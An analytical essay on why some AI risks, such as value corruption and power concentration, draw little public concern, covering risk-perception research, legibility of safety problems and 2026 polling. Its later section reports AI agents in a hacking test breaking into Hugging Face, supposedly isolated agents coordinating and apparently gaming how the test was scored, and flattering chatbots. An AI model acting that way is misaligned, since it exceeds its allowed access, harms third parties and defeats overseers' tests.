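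AI could speed up the work. Dai later suggested that philosophy might gain more from AI than science does, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. But the results would be hard to check, because people have only their own judgement to assess progress on these questions, and it may be easier for an AI system to produce convincing work than correct work. If human judgement is the part that fails, this is a serious problem for MacAskill's plan. It is a weaker objection to slowing down by a few months, which would help a little on either view.

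### Handing the question to AI

Another reply is to let AI systems do the reflecting. In a December comment on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, Will Aldred, who was considering funding work in this area, set out three positions that MacAskill might hold. In one, as Aldred put it, aligned AI would not corrupt values by accident, and a fairly simple division of resources and power would lead to a very good future. In another, the danger is real but a long pause is unrealistic, so the best available course is to make AI better at philosophy before it becomes much better at everything else.

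The third position is to leave the largest moral decisions entirely to AI. Supporters argue that if AI systems can match the best human philosophers on today's questions, there is no reason to expect them to do worse than people on unfamiliar ones. They add that AI would work much faster, and that the people who would otherwise decide, such as presidents and company heads, are rarely careful philosophers.

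That last point is good, but the proposal has two weaknesses. Developers would have to decide what counts as good philosophy when they train the system, so it could inherit their mistakes. Agreement on the proposal would also be very hard to win, because giving AI the final say on what people should value is close to the opposite of the human control that most Americans want.

Dai's more modest answer, on 22 December, was that without a pause, AI might be most useful for advice on strategy, which people are bad at, including which questions to ask. But leaders and the public would have to trust the advice, and different people could get different advice from different systems. Dai wondered what answers about philosophy Elon Musk gets from Grok, his own chatbot.

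Developers could also change how AI systems behave towards the people they advise. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview, describes shaping the personality and dispositions of AI models as a neglected way to improve the future. In the first town, an adviser with a better character might have asked the carers what they would miss if they stopped visiting, or suggested that they talk to their parents before accepting its argument. Developers could make this change without agreement on which values are correct, but someone would still have to choose the character, and critics who disagree about the sixteen-year-old will disagree about that choice too.

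### What surveys measure instead

Pollsters have asked about several related worries. The American poll results below and those of the international Delphi panel are the closest available substitutes for a question about value corruption.

| Worry | Result | What the answer reflects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People giving up human relationships for AI companions (Reuters/Ipsos, 2025) | about two-thirds of the public worried | fear of what other people will do |
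| Less connection between people (Pew, 2024) | 57% of the public and 37% of experts highly concerned | fear of a lonelier society |
| Children and teenagers using AI in unsafe or unhealthy ways (Narrative Strategies, 2026) | 46% of voters, with a party gap of 2 points | fear for children's safety and health |
| Overreliance on AI, including emotional dependence (Delphi panel, 2025) | eighth of 24 risks as a top concern, twentieth for severity | expert views on dependence |

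People can become lonely without changing their values. A man who talks to a chatbot every night because he has no friends may still want friends as much as ever. His situation is bad by his own standards, so he can complain about it. His values would be corrupted if he stopped wanting friends and would have rejected that change on reflection. The item on children is even broader, since it could cover self-harm, sexual content or cheating at school as well as attachment to a chatbot.

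A survey of emotional reliance would have a similar problem. It would count someone who depends on a chatbot for comfort but keeps all their old commitments, and it could miss someone who uses one only for business advice but slowly comes to judge everything by profit.

Flattery is closer to the mechanism of value corruption, because a model that always agrees doesn't raise the objections a friend might. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them too much. People evidently notice crude flattery, but they can't complain about flattery they don't notice. Flattery also tends to strengthen the values someone already has, which may be harmful but doesn't always change them.

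Sharma and colleagues looked at value judgements directly, which none of these polls did. But they measured the potential for distortion within conversations, and a conversation record can't show what the person cared about a year earlier or later.

In a better study, researchers would record what people care about, randomly give some of them an AI adviser for a year or more, and then compare the groups. They would show everyone their earlier answers, give them time and the best arguments on both sides, and ask which answers they now stand by. If people with the adviser often went back to their old answers, that would be good evidence of corruption. If they kept the new ones, researchers couldn't tell whether they had grown, because they would be judging the change by their new values.

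## What makes a risk visible and motivating

Value corruption is hard to campaign against partly because its victims are content, while other dangers alarm even people who have never met a victim. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why hazards that kill similar numbers of people provoke such different reactions. Their research was mostly on diseases, floods and nuclear power, not AI, and some of their best-known results have held up better than others.

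### Dread and unfamiliarity

An engineer comparing two technologies may rank them by expected deaths, the chance of an accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed studies in which most people ranked dangers differently. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both put nuclear power first among 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings stayed close to expected deaths, put it twentieth.

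To learn what the public was responding to, researchers asked people to rate hazards on characteristics such as whether those exposed can control the danger and whether its effects are delayed. Slovic's best-known chart covers 81 hazards and 15 characteristics. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding such patterns, reduced them to two scales. "Dread" covers catastrophic harm that people feel they can't control, such as nuclear fallout or nerve gas. "Unknown risk" covers dangers that are new or hard to detect, such as radiation and DNA technology. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) reports that researchers have found the same two scales in several countries.

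A virus that terrorists engineered with AI would probably score high on both scales. Growing reliance on chatbots would score low on dread, because it is gradual and people feel they can stop whenever they like. Weber makes a similar point about climate change, which seems controllable to someone who imagines moving from Miami to Vancouver when Florida gets too hot.

These correlations don't prove that dread makes people judge a hazard as risky. Someone who already thinks nuclear power is very risky may call it dreadful for that reason. Reactions also depend on how newspapers, campaigners and officials respond to a danger. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) argues that social processes amplify or weaken people's first reactions, and offers this as an explanation of why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern.

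An "unknown" risk in Slovic's sense is also different from an unnoticed one. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* lists invisibility among the things that make a danger more frightening. Invisibility makes radiation more frightening because people have heard that radiation kills. Most people don't yet believe that value corruption is a danger, so its invisibility doesn't make them fear it.

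A risk's name also affects how much people fear it. Weber cites research by Sinaceur and Heath in which reports of "mad cow disease" caused more fear than reports that used a scientific name for the same illness. "Value corruption" and "epistemic degradation" are similarly technical names. A plainer description would probably raise more concern, but it would also change what people were agreeing to.

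### Events that come easily to mind

People often have to judge how common something is without statistics. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people do this by noticing how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it misleads people when something is memorable for another reason.

In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Afterwards, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly said that the more famous sex had more names on the list. Another group, asked to write down the names from memory, recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

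In a better-known experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, is more common as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in the middle, and 105 people said that most of the five letters were more common in first place.

The error has been replicated. FORRT's *Availability*, a record of replication attempts, lists a successful one from 2016 with about 2,900 participants. The explanation that people judge frequency by how easily words come to mind is less certain. *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased* (Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1998) tested a wider range of letters in German. The students found it easier to think of words by first letter, so if they had judged by ease, they should have rated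 nearly every letter as more common at the start of words. Instead, their judgements mostly followed the true frequencies.

Sedlmeier and colleagues also cite a criticism by Lopes and Oden. Twelve of the 20 English consonants are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third, so someone who knew only this would sensibly guess "first" for any consonant and be wrong about all five that Tversky and Kahneman chose. A replication that uses the same five letters can reproduce the error without showing its cause.

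Writers on risk often combine this theory with a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, who asked Americans to estimate deaths from 41 causes. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) casts doubt on the usual summary of that study, that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as murder because the news is full of them. It reanalysed the 1978 data together with later German and Swiss studies. Only the 1978 participants clearly overestimated dramatic deaths, and all the data together favoured the view that people make no such error. The media did report too many dramatic deaths in all three countries. The American newspapers, for instance, ran 9.6 times as many reports of murder as of suicide, although suicide was more common.

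Pachur's further analyses suggest that people think of friends, relatives and acquaintances when they estimate how common a cause of death is, and give less weight to what they have seen in the news. If people judge AI harms in the same way, a cousin who has lost a translation job may influence their view more than a month of headlines. This comparison is speculative, because estimating deaths from a familiar disease is different from worrying about a new technology.

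No one has lived through an AI-assisted coup. Tversky and Kahneman speculated that people judge the likelihood of an unprecedented event by trying to imagine a story leading from the present to that event, and consider it very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind. They did not test this. They also quoted a study of flood planning by Robert Kates, who called people on flood plains "prisoners of their experience" because they prepared only for floods as large as recent ones.

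Fiction can help people picture a risk they haven't experienced, as *The Terminator* does for loss of control. The nearest equivalent for value corruption is probably Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but its rulers make people shallow and contented on purpose. A story in which helpful AI systems have the same effect by accident would be harder to tell because it has no villain.

### One victim or many

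Campaigners often build an appeal around one named person because they expect people to care more about an identified victim than about statistics. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. In a 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people five dollars and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14.

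Later studies have cast doubt on this result. Lee and Feeley combined the available experiments in 2016 and found a very small average effect, with a correlation of about 0.05. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no effect.

So there is little reason to think one sympathetic victim will change public opinion about AI. A named victim can still matter in other ways, such as suing or testifying to a committee, neither of which depends on how much strangers donate.

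### Learning from experience and from descriptions

Weber's explanation for the weak public reaction to climate change starts from the claim that worry, more than calculation, makes people protect themselves. Living through bad consequences makes people worry much more than reading about them does.

The evidence comes partly from an experiment with two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing. Both decks pay $9 on average, but only the second is risky. When the experimenters described the decks in full, 72 percent of people chose the safe one. When people learned about the decks by drawing as many practice cards as they liked, only 24 percent chose it.

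A person who draws five cards from the risky deck has a 59 percent chance of never seeing a blank (0.9^5). Even people who have seen one tend to give it too little weight, because they rely more on their latest draws, which seldom include a rare event. Weber thinks this is why some parents refuse a vaccine that doctors recommend. The parents read that one child in 14,000 will have a seizure, while the doctor remembers thousands of children who were fine.

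Experience therefore makes people worry more about frequent harms and less about rare ones. The experiment used small winnings instead of losses, and nobody knows how well the result carries over to fear of an AI disaster. But the effect on rare harms should worry anyone concerned about such a disaster. If an attack had a 2 percent chance of happening each year, there would still be an 82 percent chance of a decade without one, and most people would take that as a sign of safety.

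Delay seems to matter less to people who learn from experience. In a later climate experiment by Dutt and Gonzalez, people who read a description took more risks when the harm would come late or cost little. Timing and cost made no difference to those who learned by experience. Experience may therefore help people take a slow harm seriously, though these participants were no more careful when the harm would cost a lot.

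Weber also warns anyone who wants to raise concern that people may have a limited capacity for worry. When researchers gave Argentine farmers a forecast of bad weather, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation had not changed. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no similar effect for AI, perhaps because a story about one AI danger also reminds people of the others.

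The other warning is that worried people may stop after taking one precaution. Weber found that farmers who feared climate change in the early 1990s typically changed one thing, such as their irrigation or how they sold their crops, and hardly ever two. A single step seems to relieve the worry even when most of the danger remains. Legislators might likewise ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements and consider the problem of AI and truth solved. Nobody seems to have tested this on legislators, who also have other reasons to stop after one law.

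### Problems that leaders can't see

Public worry is not the only thing that can hold AI back. A few company heads and officials decide when to release a powerful system or allow its release, and Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) is about what they notice. A problem is legible to someone who can easily see that it exists and that nobody has solved it. The argument has four steps:

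1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or to let others release it, while they can see that a safety problem is still open.
2. Other problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, and leaders may well go ahead without a solution to these.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.
4. Making an illegible problem legible gives leaders a reason to wait, so it is almost as good as solving it.

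Good work on one problem can make the outcome worse if it leads a company to release its system sooner, while another problem is still unsolved. Suppose a company will release its system as soon as it solves problem A, which will take four years. Problem B, which its managers don't know about, will take six, so the release will come two years before B can be solved. If extra researchers solve A in two years, that gap grows to four. If someone convinces the managers that B is real, they wait the full six years.

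Dai's examples of legible problems include stopping AI from helping terrorists build biological weapons. The essay gives no examples of illegible problems because most readers would dismiss them as unreal, which is what makes them illegible. Dai later listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025), including AI manipulating people, AI-granted power corrupting human values, and AI systems coordinating so well that resources and power become concentrated. Dai thus treats catastrophic misuse as a clear example of a legible problem, and parts of value corruption and concentration of power as illegible.

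A risk that everyone already sees is the easiest to build a coalition around, but if Dai's argument is right, it may also be the least useful one to solve. One reader reported caring slightly less about protecting against AI-assisted weapons after reading Dai's essay.

### Objections to the argument

The most common objection in the comments was that leaders release AI despite problems that anyone can see. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. Another thought competition would make companies release a system even if someone clearly showed it had a 20 percent chance of catastrophic problems.

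Dai replied that the argument still works for whichever problems do delay a release. That is right, but it doesn't identify those problems, and there may be few of them. In 2025, developers who could not rule out weapons risks released their models anyway, with extra safeguards. This counts against the idea that a visible problem stops a company, but it fits the idea that solving a visible problem clears the way for a release. We can't tell how much the safeguards sped up the releases without knowing how long the companies would have waited without them.

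Legibility also comes in degrees and depends on the audience. Dai acknowledges that treating it as all-or-nothing is a simplification. The degrees matter because work on a partly visible problem can make it more visible. For example, a researcher who keeps failing to stop people from tricking chatbots into giving dangerous advice produces good evidence for caution. Audiences differ even among specialists. One commenter noted that gradual disempowerment seemed obvious to some AI safety researchers and a non-issue to others, who thought that solving alignment would take care of it, so legislators are unlikely to agree on it yet.

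Work on visible problems can also help solve hidden ones. Dai attributes a version of this reply to Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. In this version, researchers may need the skills they gain by controlling today's AI systems before they can control systems far more capable than people. Another commenter added that problems become easier to solve as they become visible, because researchers can then run experiments on them. Dai asked Christiano in response whether there are still less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

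Some solutions to visible problems make hidden ones worse. A commenter gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes chatbots more polite and helpful, but it could also worsen value corruption, given what Sharma and colleagues found about ratings.

Dai's argument is most convincing when a problem is the last thing delaying a release and solving it has little other value. Neither condition clearly holds for catastrophic misuse. Companies release models for many reasons besides having solved their safety problems, and a safeguard that stops a biological attack saves lives whether or not it speeds up a release.

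In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai doubts that all the problems he lists can become visible to the people who matter. An alternative is to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they stop treating an empty list of known problems as permission to proceed. This is good advice for anyone making an irreversible decision, but it would be hard to turn into a rule, since no company could prove that it had found every problem. It is also a poor basis for a campaign, because Weber expects people to ignore a danger that has no story or example.

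### Five features compared

Five features seem likely to decide whether people notice a risk and agree that it needs action: sudden onset, a named victim, an identifiable culprit, a personal stake and an agreed baseline. On sudden onset, Nieman Reports notes that people fear things that kill many at once, like a plane crash, more than heart disease, which kills far more people one at a time. A named victim can complain, and an identifiable culprit gives people someone to stop. People have a personal stake when they expect the harm to reach them or someone close to them. An agreed baseline lets them say what has got worse. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections, and nobody has measured them.

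| Risk | Sudden onset | Named victim | Identifiable culprit | Personal stake | Agreed baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic misuse | Yes | Yes, after an attack | Usually, though less so for cyberattacks | Seems remote until an attack | Yes |
| Loss of control | Sometimes | Yes, after an accident | Perhaps the developer | Seems remote until an accident | Mostly |
| Concentration of power | Only in a coup | Sometimes | Yes, but people name different ones | Clearer for income than for political power | Partly |
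| Epistemic degradation | Only for single fakes | For deepfakes | Sometimes | Moderate | For deepfakes, but not for most political claims |
| Value corruption | No | No | Rarely | Large but unnoticed | No |

Catastrophic misuse scores highest and value corruption lowest, which matches how much attention each receives. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone filling in such a table already knows which risks do well in polls and may score them accordingly. The features also don't deserve equal weight. Evidence on named victims suggests that having them should count for little, at least as a source of sympathy.

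Identifying a culprit can also unite people or divide them. Everyone opposes the terrorist, but agreement on concentration of power breaks down when someone names the person who might seize it. Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory, which Weber summarises, may explain why. They argued that groups pay attention to the dangers that threaten their own way of life, so egalitarian groups see a threat where hierarchical ones see an opportunity. An egalitarian may worry most about billionaires who control AI companies, while someone who trusts established leaders may see those companies as a national asset.

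The table also fails to predict how strongly people worry. Catastrophic misuse does well on most features, yet the weapons item came near the bottom of YouGov's list when only people who were very concerned were counted. Misuse does badly only on personal stake.

### Why job loss leads the polls

A sudden onset and a clear culprit do not seem to be the main things that make people worry about a risk. Job loss is mostly gradual, and it is spread over thousands of employers who each have their own reasons for cutting staff. Some of it has no visible victim, because a company that stops hiring graduates never meets the people it would have hired. Becoming unable to think or decide without AI is slower still, and people do it to themselves. Yet these two worries ranked second and third among the five outcomes in the October ABC poll and took the top two places in Anthropic's survey.

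A personal stake is the most likely reason that job loss and declining skills motivate people. Most adults have a job or depend on someone who has one, and many have noticed that they no longer remember phone numbers or find their way without a navigation app. People can also recognize both harms without philosophical argument, because they know what they earned last year and what they used to be able to do.

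The same explanation fits the election fights over data centres, which are not deadly but may raise local electricity bills. It also fits deepfakes, which anyone can come across on a phone and which worry people more intensely than weapons do.

But direct experience can't explain all the concern. Most people who fear for jobs have not lost one to AI. ABC also asked about the elimination of "many jobs", not the respondent's own, so someone with a secure pension can give the same answer as a worried truck driver.

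People could also be drawing on experience of something similar. Nearly everyone knows what unemployment after a factory closure or a recession does to a family. They only have to imagine AI as a new cause, so they can easily come up with the story that Tversky and Kahneman thought people look for. Part of that story may come from people they know, as Pachur's findings would suggest. Similar experience would also explain why hacking ranks so high. Many people have had to change a stolen password or replace a bank card, although the disaster that experts fear would be much bigger.

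A pollster could test this explanation by asking the same people every few months whether AI has affected their work or that of someone they know, and checking whether their concern rises afterwards. A single survey would not be enough, because people who already dislike AI may be quicker to blame it for a layoff. If concern rose no faster among people with a personal connection than among others, this explanation would be less plausible, and media coverage or a general dislike of AI would be more likely explanations.

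Even if the explanation is right, having a personal stake in a risk doesn't give people a remedy for it. Weber suggests that worry may be necessary for action but not sufficient. Most people who worry about becoming dependent on chatbots keep using them, and the economists who signed *We Must Act Now* could not say which policies would protect jobs.

### Where experience can replace a dramatic event

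Personal experience can probably motivate people without a dramatic event when a harm is frequent, easy to notice and similar to something they already know. Job loss, scams and deepfakes meet these conditions. A catastrophic attack or an AI system escaping its operators does not, and people take each month without such an event as a sign that the danger was exaggerated.

Concentration of power is only partly visible to the public. People will experience some of its economic effects directly, for example if wages fall, or if every firm in an industry relies on the same AI company and has to accept its prices. They may also encounter automated power in small ways, such as when software rejects a benefits claim and no official will review it. Such experiences may already contribute to the strong concern about declining human oversight in YouGov's survey. A campaign for the right to appeal to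 a person could draw on them to win support in both parties, because supporters of both dislike having to argue with a machine.

People can't rely on experience to warn them of a seizure of political power. If the army's AI systems were secretly loyal to one man, people might not feel the effects until they could no longer vote him out. Weber notes that climate change will eventually alarm people by harming them, but perhaps too late. A coup could also alarm people too late, and it could take away their means of responding. Inspections and audits would have to reveal the danger in advance, so support for them must come from people who have never seen the harm.

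Value corruption is the least visible and motivating risk, because people's own experience gives them little reason to take it seriously. Each conversation with a flattering chatbot is pleasant, and any loss is too small to notice. Weber (2010), in *What shapes perceptions of climate change?*, observes that gradual change is hard to detect from personal experience. A shift in values is even harder to detect than a warming climate, because thermometers can measure warming independently, while people have only their changing values to judge the shift by.

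Other people may notice changes in an AI user that the user doesn't. A parent can see that a teenager has stopped calling friends, and a husband can see that his wife now judges everything by what her assistant would recommend. Many of the Americans who worry about AI companions are presumably worried about someone else. Public agreement about value corruption will therefore probably begin with people who see it in others, especially parents. That favours rules for children, but it helps little in a town where everyone has changed together, because few people there would notice the change.

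## Whether incidents and warnings change minds

Some people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to convince doubters but small enough to recover from. Something close to that happened in 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' computers and the heads of leading AI firms then asked for slower progress. Long before that, political scientists and economists had developed theories of how a problem reaches the agenda, the short list of subjects that officials are seriously working on. Three of these theories make different predictions about AI.

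### Three theories of the agenda

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He describes a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The public and officials learn of it at almost the same time, so officials can't manage the news before it gets out. The event gives an opening to groups that already wanted change. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped end more than a decade of deadlock in Congress over liability for spills, and a new law followed in 1990. If no organised group is ready to use the event, attention may fade without much result.

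Birkland's theory predicts that a spectacular AI failure will quickly lead to hearings and proposals, especially now that many groups campaign on AI safety. It predicts much less about how worried the public will be, because Birkland was mainly explaining what legislators pay attention to.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon concluded that the problems people notice, the policies specialists work out, and the politics of elections and public mood develop largely separately. A major change becomes likely when all three come together, in what he called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so advocates need a proposal ready before one opens. On this account, an AI incident supplies only the problem, and little will follow if the president is hostile or nobody has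 drafted a workable bill.

The economist Anthony Downs expected alarm to fade. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described a cycle of five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public hardly notices.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved.
3. People realise what a solution would cost.
4. Interest declines.
5. The problem gets occasional attention, while the agencies and programmes created during the alarm often survive.

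Downs thought an issue would go through this cycle if most people don't suffer from it directly, if its causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and if it stops being exciting. Loss of control meets the first two conditions so far. Job loss would stop meeting the first condition if layoffs spread, so concern about jobs should last longer than concern about loss of control.

Public concern about a risk can fall sharply, as it has with terrorism. In the month after the September 11 attacks, 46 percent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's top problem, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). In August 2026, less than 1 percent did. Despite this decline, the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, still exists.

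### The incidents and the warnings

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

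More warnings followed in September. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that one Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction and that another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then backed a slower pace, in the appeals already described.

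The Hugging Face attack fits Birkland's definition fairly well because it was sudden and unusual, and suggested that worse could happen. But nobody died, most people had never used the company whose systems the agents entered, and there was much less visible damage than in an oil spill.

### What the polls can and can't show

Reuters and the pollster Ipsos asked Americans about AI repeatedly in this period. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, another Reuters story, gives the October results. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on related questions that The Economist and YouGov asked in May. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) covers Gallup's annual question to workers.

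| View | Earlier result | Later result | What the comparison can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | roughly the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | No sign of a change |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos, adults) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | A rise that could be chance |
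| AI is developing too fast (YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 71%, May 2026 | 64%, September 2026 | Very little, because the pollsters differ |
| Technology could make my job obsolete (Gallup, workers) | 20%, August 2025 | 27%, August 2026 | Probably a real rise |

The result on humankind is the best test of whether the incidents made people more afraid of losing control, because Reuters compared voters with voters and the later poll ran from 30 September to 5 October, after both the attack and the appeals. The polls could still have missed a true rise of 3 or 4 points since August 2025, though a jump of 10 points would have been obvious. This assumes that the October sample was about as large as the one in Ipsos (2026), a typical monthly poll of 1,262 adults from June, which had a margin of error of 3.2 points for registered voters.

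Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67 percent of 4,446 adults in August 2025 expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people could not ultimately control. The lower figure of 62 percent from October 2026 does not show that fear fell, because it is for voters and concerns the future of humankind, while the Ipsos figure is for all adults and covers uncontrollable consequences of any kind.

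The rise from 36 to 39 percent is weak evidence too. Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults in September, and if the August sample was similar, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points, larger than the change itself. The 39 percent was the highest result since Reuters and Ipsos first asked the question in March, but any series has a highest result. The rise also doesn't measure the effect of the attack, because both polls came after it. At most, it reflects what people heard between the August poll and 20 September, when the later poll ended.

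The September poll also found that 55 percent thought slowing AI down would be good, and 13 percent thought it would be bad. This is a single reading, taken after company heads had called for a slowdown, so we can't tell from it whether they persuaded anyone. In May, 71 percent of Americans had already told YouGov that AI was moving too fast.

Headlines can add to the confusion. Gazzetta.gr's Greek article *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time, in Chapman University's annual survey. AI's harm to politics ranked third, at 52 percent, and its harm to the economy ranked seventh, at 50 percent. But Chapman had not asked specifically about AI before, and it interviewed people in April, three months before the attack.

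### Whether opinion had already reached its ceiling

The result may be flat because nearly everyone who could be persuaded of the danger already had been. In May 2023, long before the incidents, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The wording differs, so the match with 62 percent is partly luck, but the poll suggests that a majority was ready to accept this kind of statement soon after ChatGPT appeared.

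Worry about AI in general can go higher than 62 percent, though. In the October poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for foreign competition and 60 percent for illegal immigration. Opinion about AI's effect on society had even more room to change. In September, 39 percent called it negative, 11 percent positive, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. If the summer's news had been very persuasive, many of these undecided people should have become negative.

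A better version of the explanation is that the question is too easy to agree with. Someone who thought in June that AI had a 2 percent chance of escaping human control, and in October that it had a 20 percent chance, could truthfully say both times that it "could" happen, so the poll would not show the change. The wording of the October ABC poll, in which only a third saw a "high risk" of extinction, would be more sensitive to such a shift, but there is no matching result from before July.

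Worry could also have risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans, leaving the total about the same. Trump was calling warnings about AI a hoax while many Democrats were taking them up. Polls of the usual size couldn't detect opposite shifts of, say, 5 points, because a change within either party would have to exceed about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance.

A less likely explanation is that people hadn't heard the news. In the September poll, 69 percent said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be many people.

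Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center could provide a better test. The center put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and to a similar number between 16 June and 19 July. Nearly all of the second round took place before anyone outside OpenAI could have known that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A third round with the same wording would allow a clean comparison of opinion before and after the news, provided the questions measure how likely or how serious people think the danger is.

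### Whether AI became more important to voters

The incidents may have made people care more about AI without increasing the number who worry about it. The best measure from before July is Gallup's open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. In Gallup (2026), a telephone survey of 1,200 adults from 1 to 19 July, fewer than half a percent named the advance of computers or technology. Only 1 percent named unemployment, and some of them may have had AI in mind. Almost nobody volunteered AI as the top problem, even though most people would have said it worried them if asked directly.

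By autumn, AI scored much higher when pollsters supplied a list of issues. An AP-NORC poll, reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, found that about four in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make new AI laws a high priority. That was about as many as wanted an investigation of the Trump administration, but only half as many as wanted action on living costs. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) likewise puts the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top of voters' priorities.

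The contrast between less than half a percent and four in ten comes largely from offering people a list, so these results don't show that AI's importance rose after July. To find out whether the incidents mattered, we would need Gallup's open-ended figure for technology from the autumn. Even a rise to 5 percent would be large, though far smaller than the rise for terrorism after the September 11 attacks.

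Opposition to data centres, the most visible AI issue of the November elections, was already widespread before July. In May, seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Later polls by other organisations found 65 to 76 percent opposed, so there was no clear shift in July. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished the day before the election, 42 percent of registered voters said limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue to them (*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections*, 2026). In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

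Opponents of data centers mostly gave local reasons. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers describe asking 1,000 adults in August to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed general distrust of AI or the industry. The survey took place a month after the Hugging Face attack, so if many people had connected data centers with runaway agents, their answers should have shown it.

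Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear that AI will replace them and take their jobs. He may be partly right, since people can vote against a building more easily than against a technology. But his group has a reason to read the result that way, and most people in the August survey gave reasons that would apply equally to a noisy factory.

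### Whether slow exposure matters more

Worry about technology replacing jobs seems to be growing without any single event behind it. A record 27 percent of workers told Gallup that technology could make their jobs obsolete, about double the 13 percent in 2017. The rise over the past year is less certain than the one since 2017, because only the employed part of Gallup's sample answers the question. RTT News' summary of the survey, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*, adds that fears of layoffs, lower wages and reduced hours hardly changed over the year. General gloom about the economy would probably have raised those fears too, so it probably doesn't explain the growing worry about technology.

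Gallup interviewed these workers between 3 and 24 August, so the July attack could in principle have influenced them, but an attack on a software company gives an accountant no obvious reason to fear for her job. Among college graduates, the largest increase came earlier, from 8 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2023, when people first tried tools that could write and program. The March Quinnipiac poll showed that views of AI's effect on daily life were also becoming more negative well before July. A slight majority in that poll thought AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

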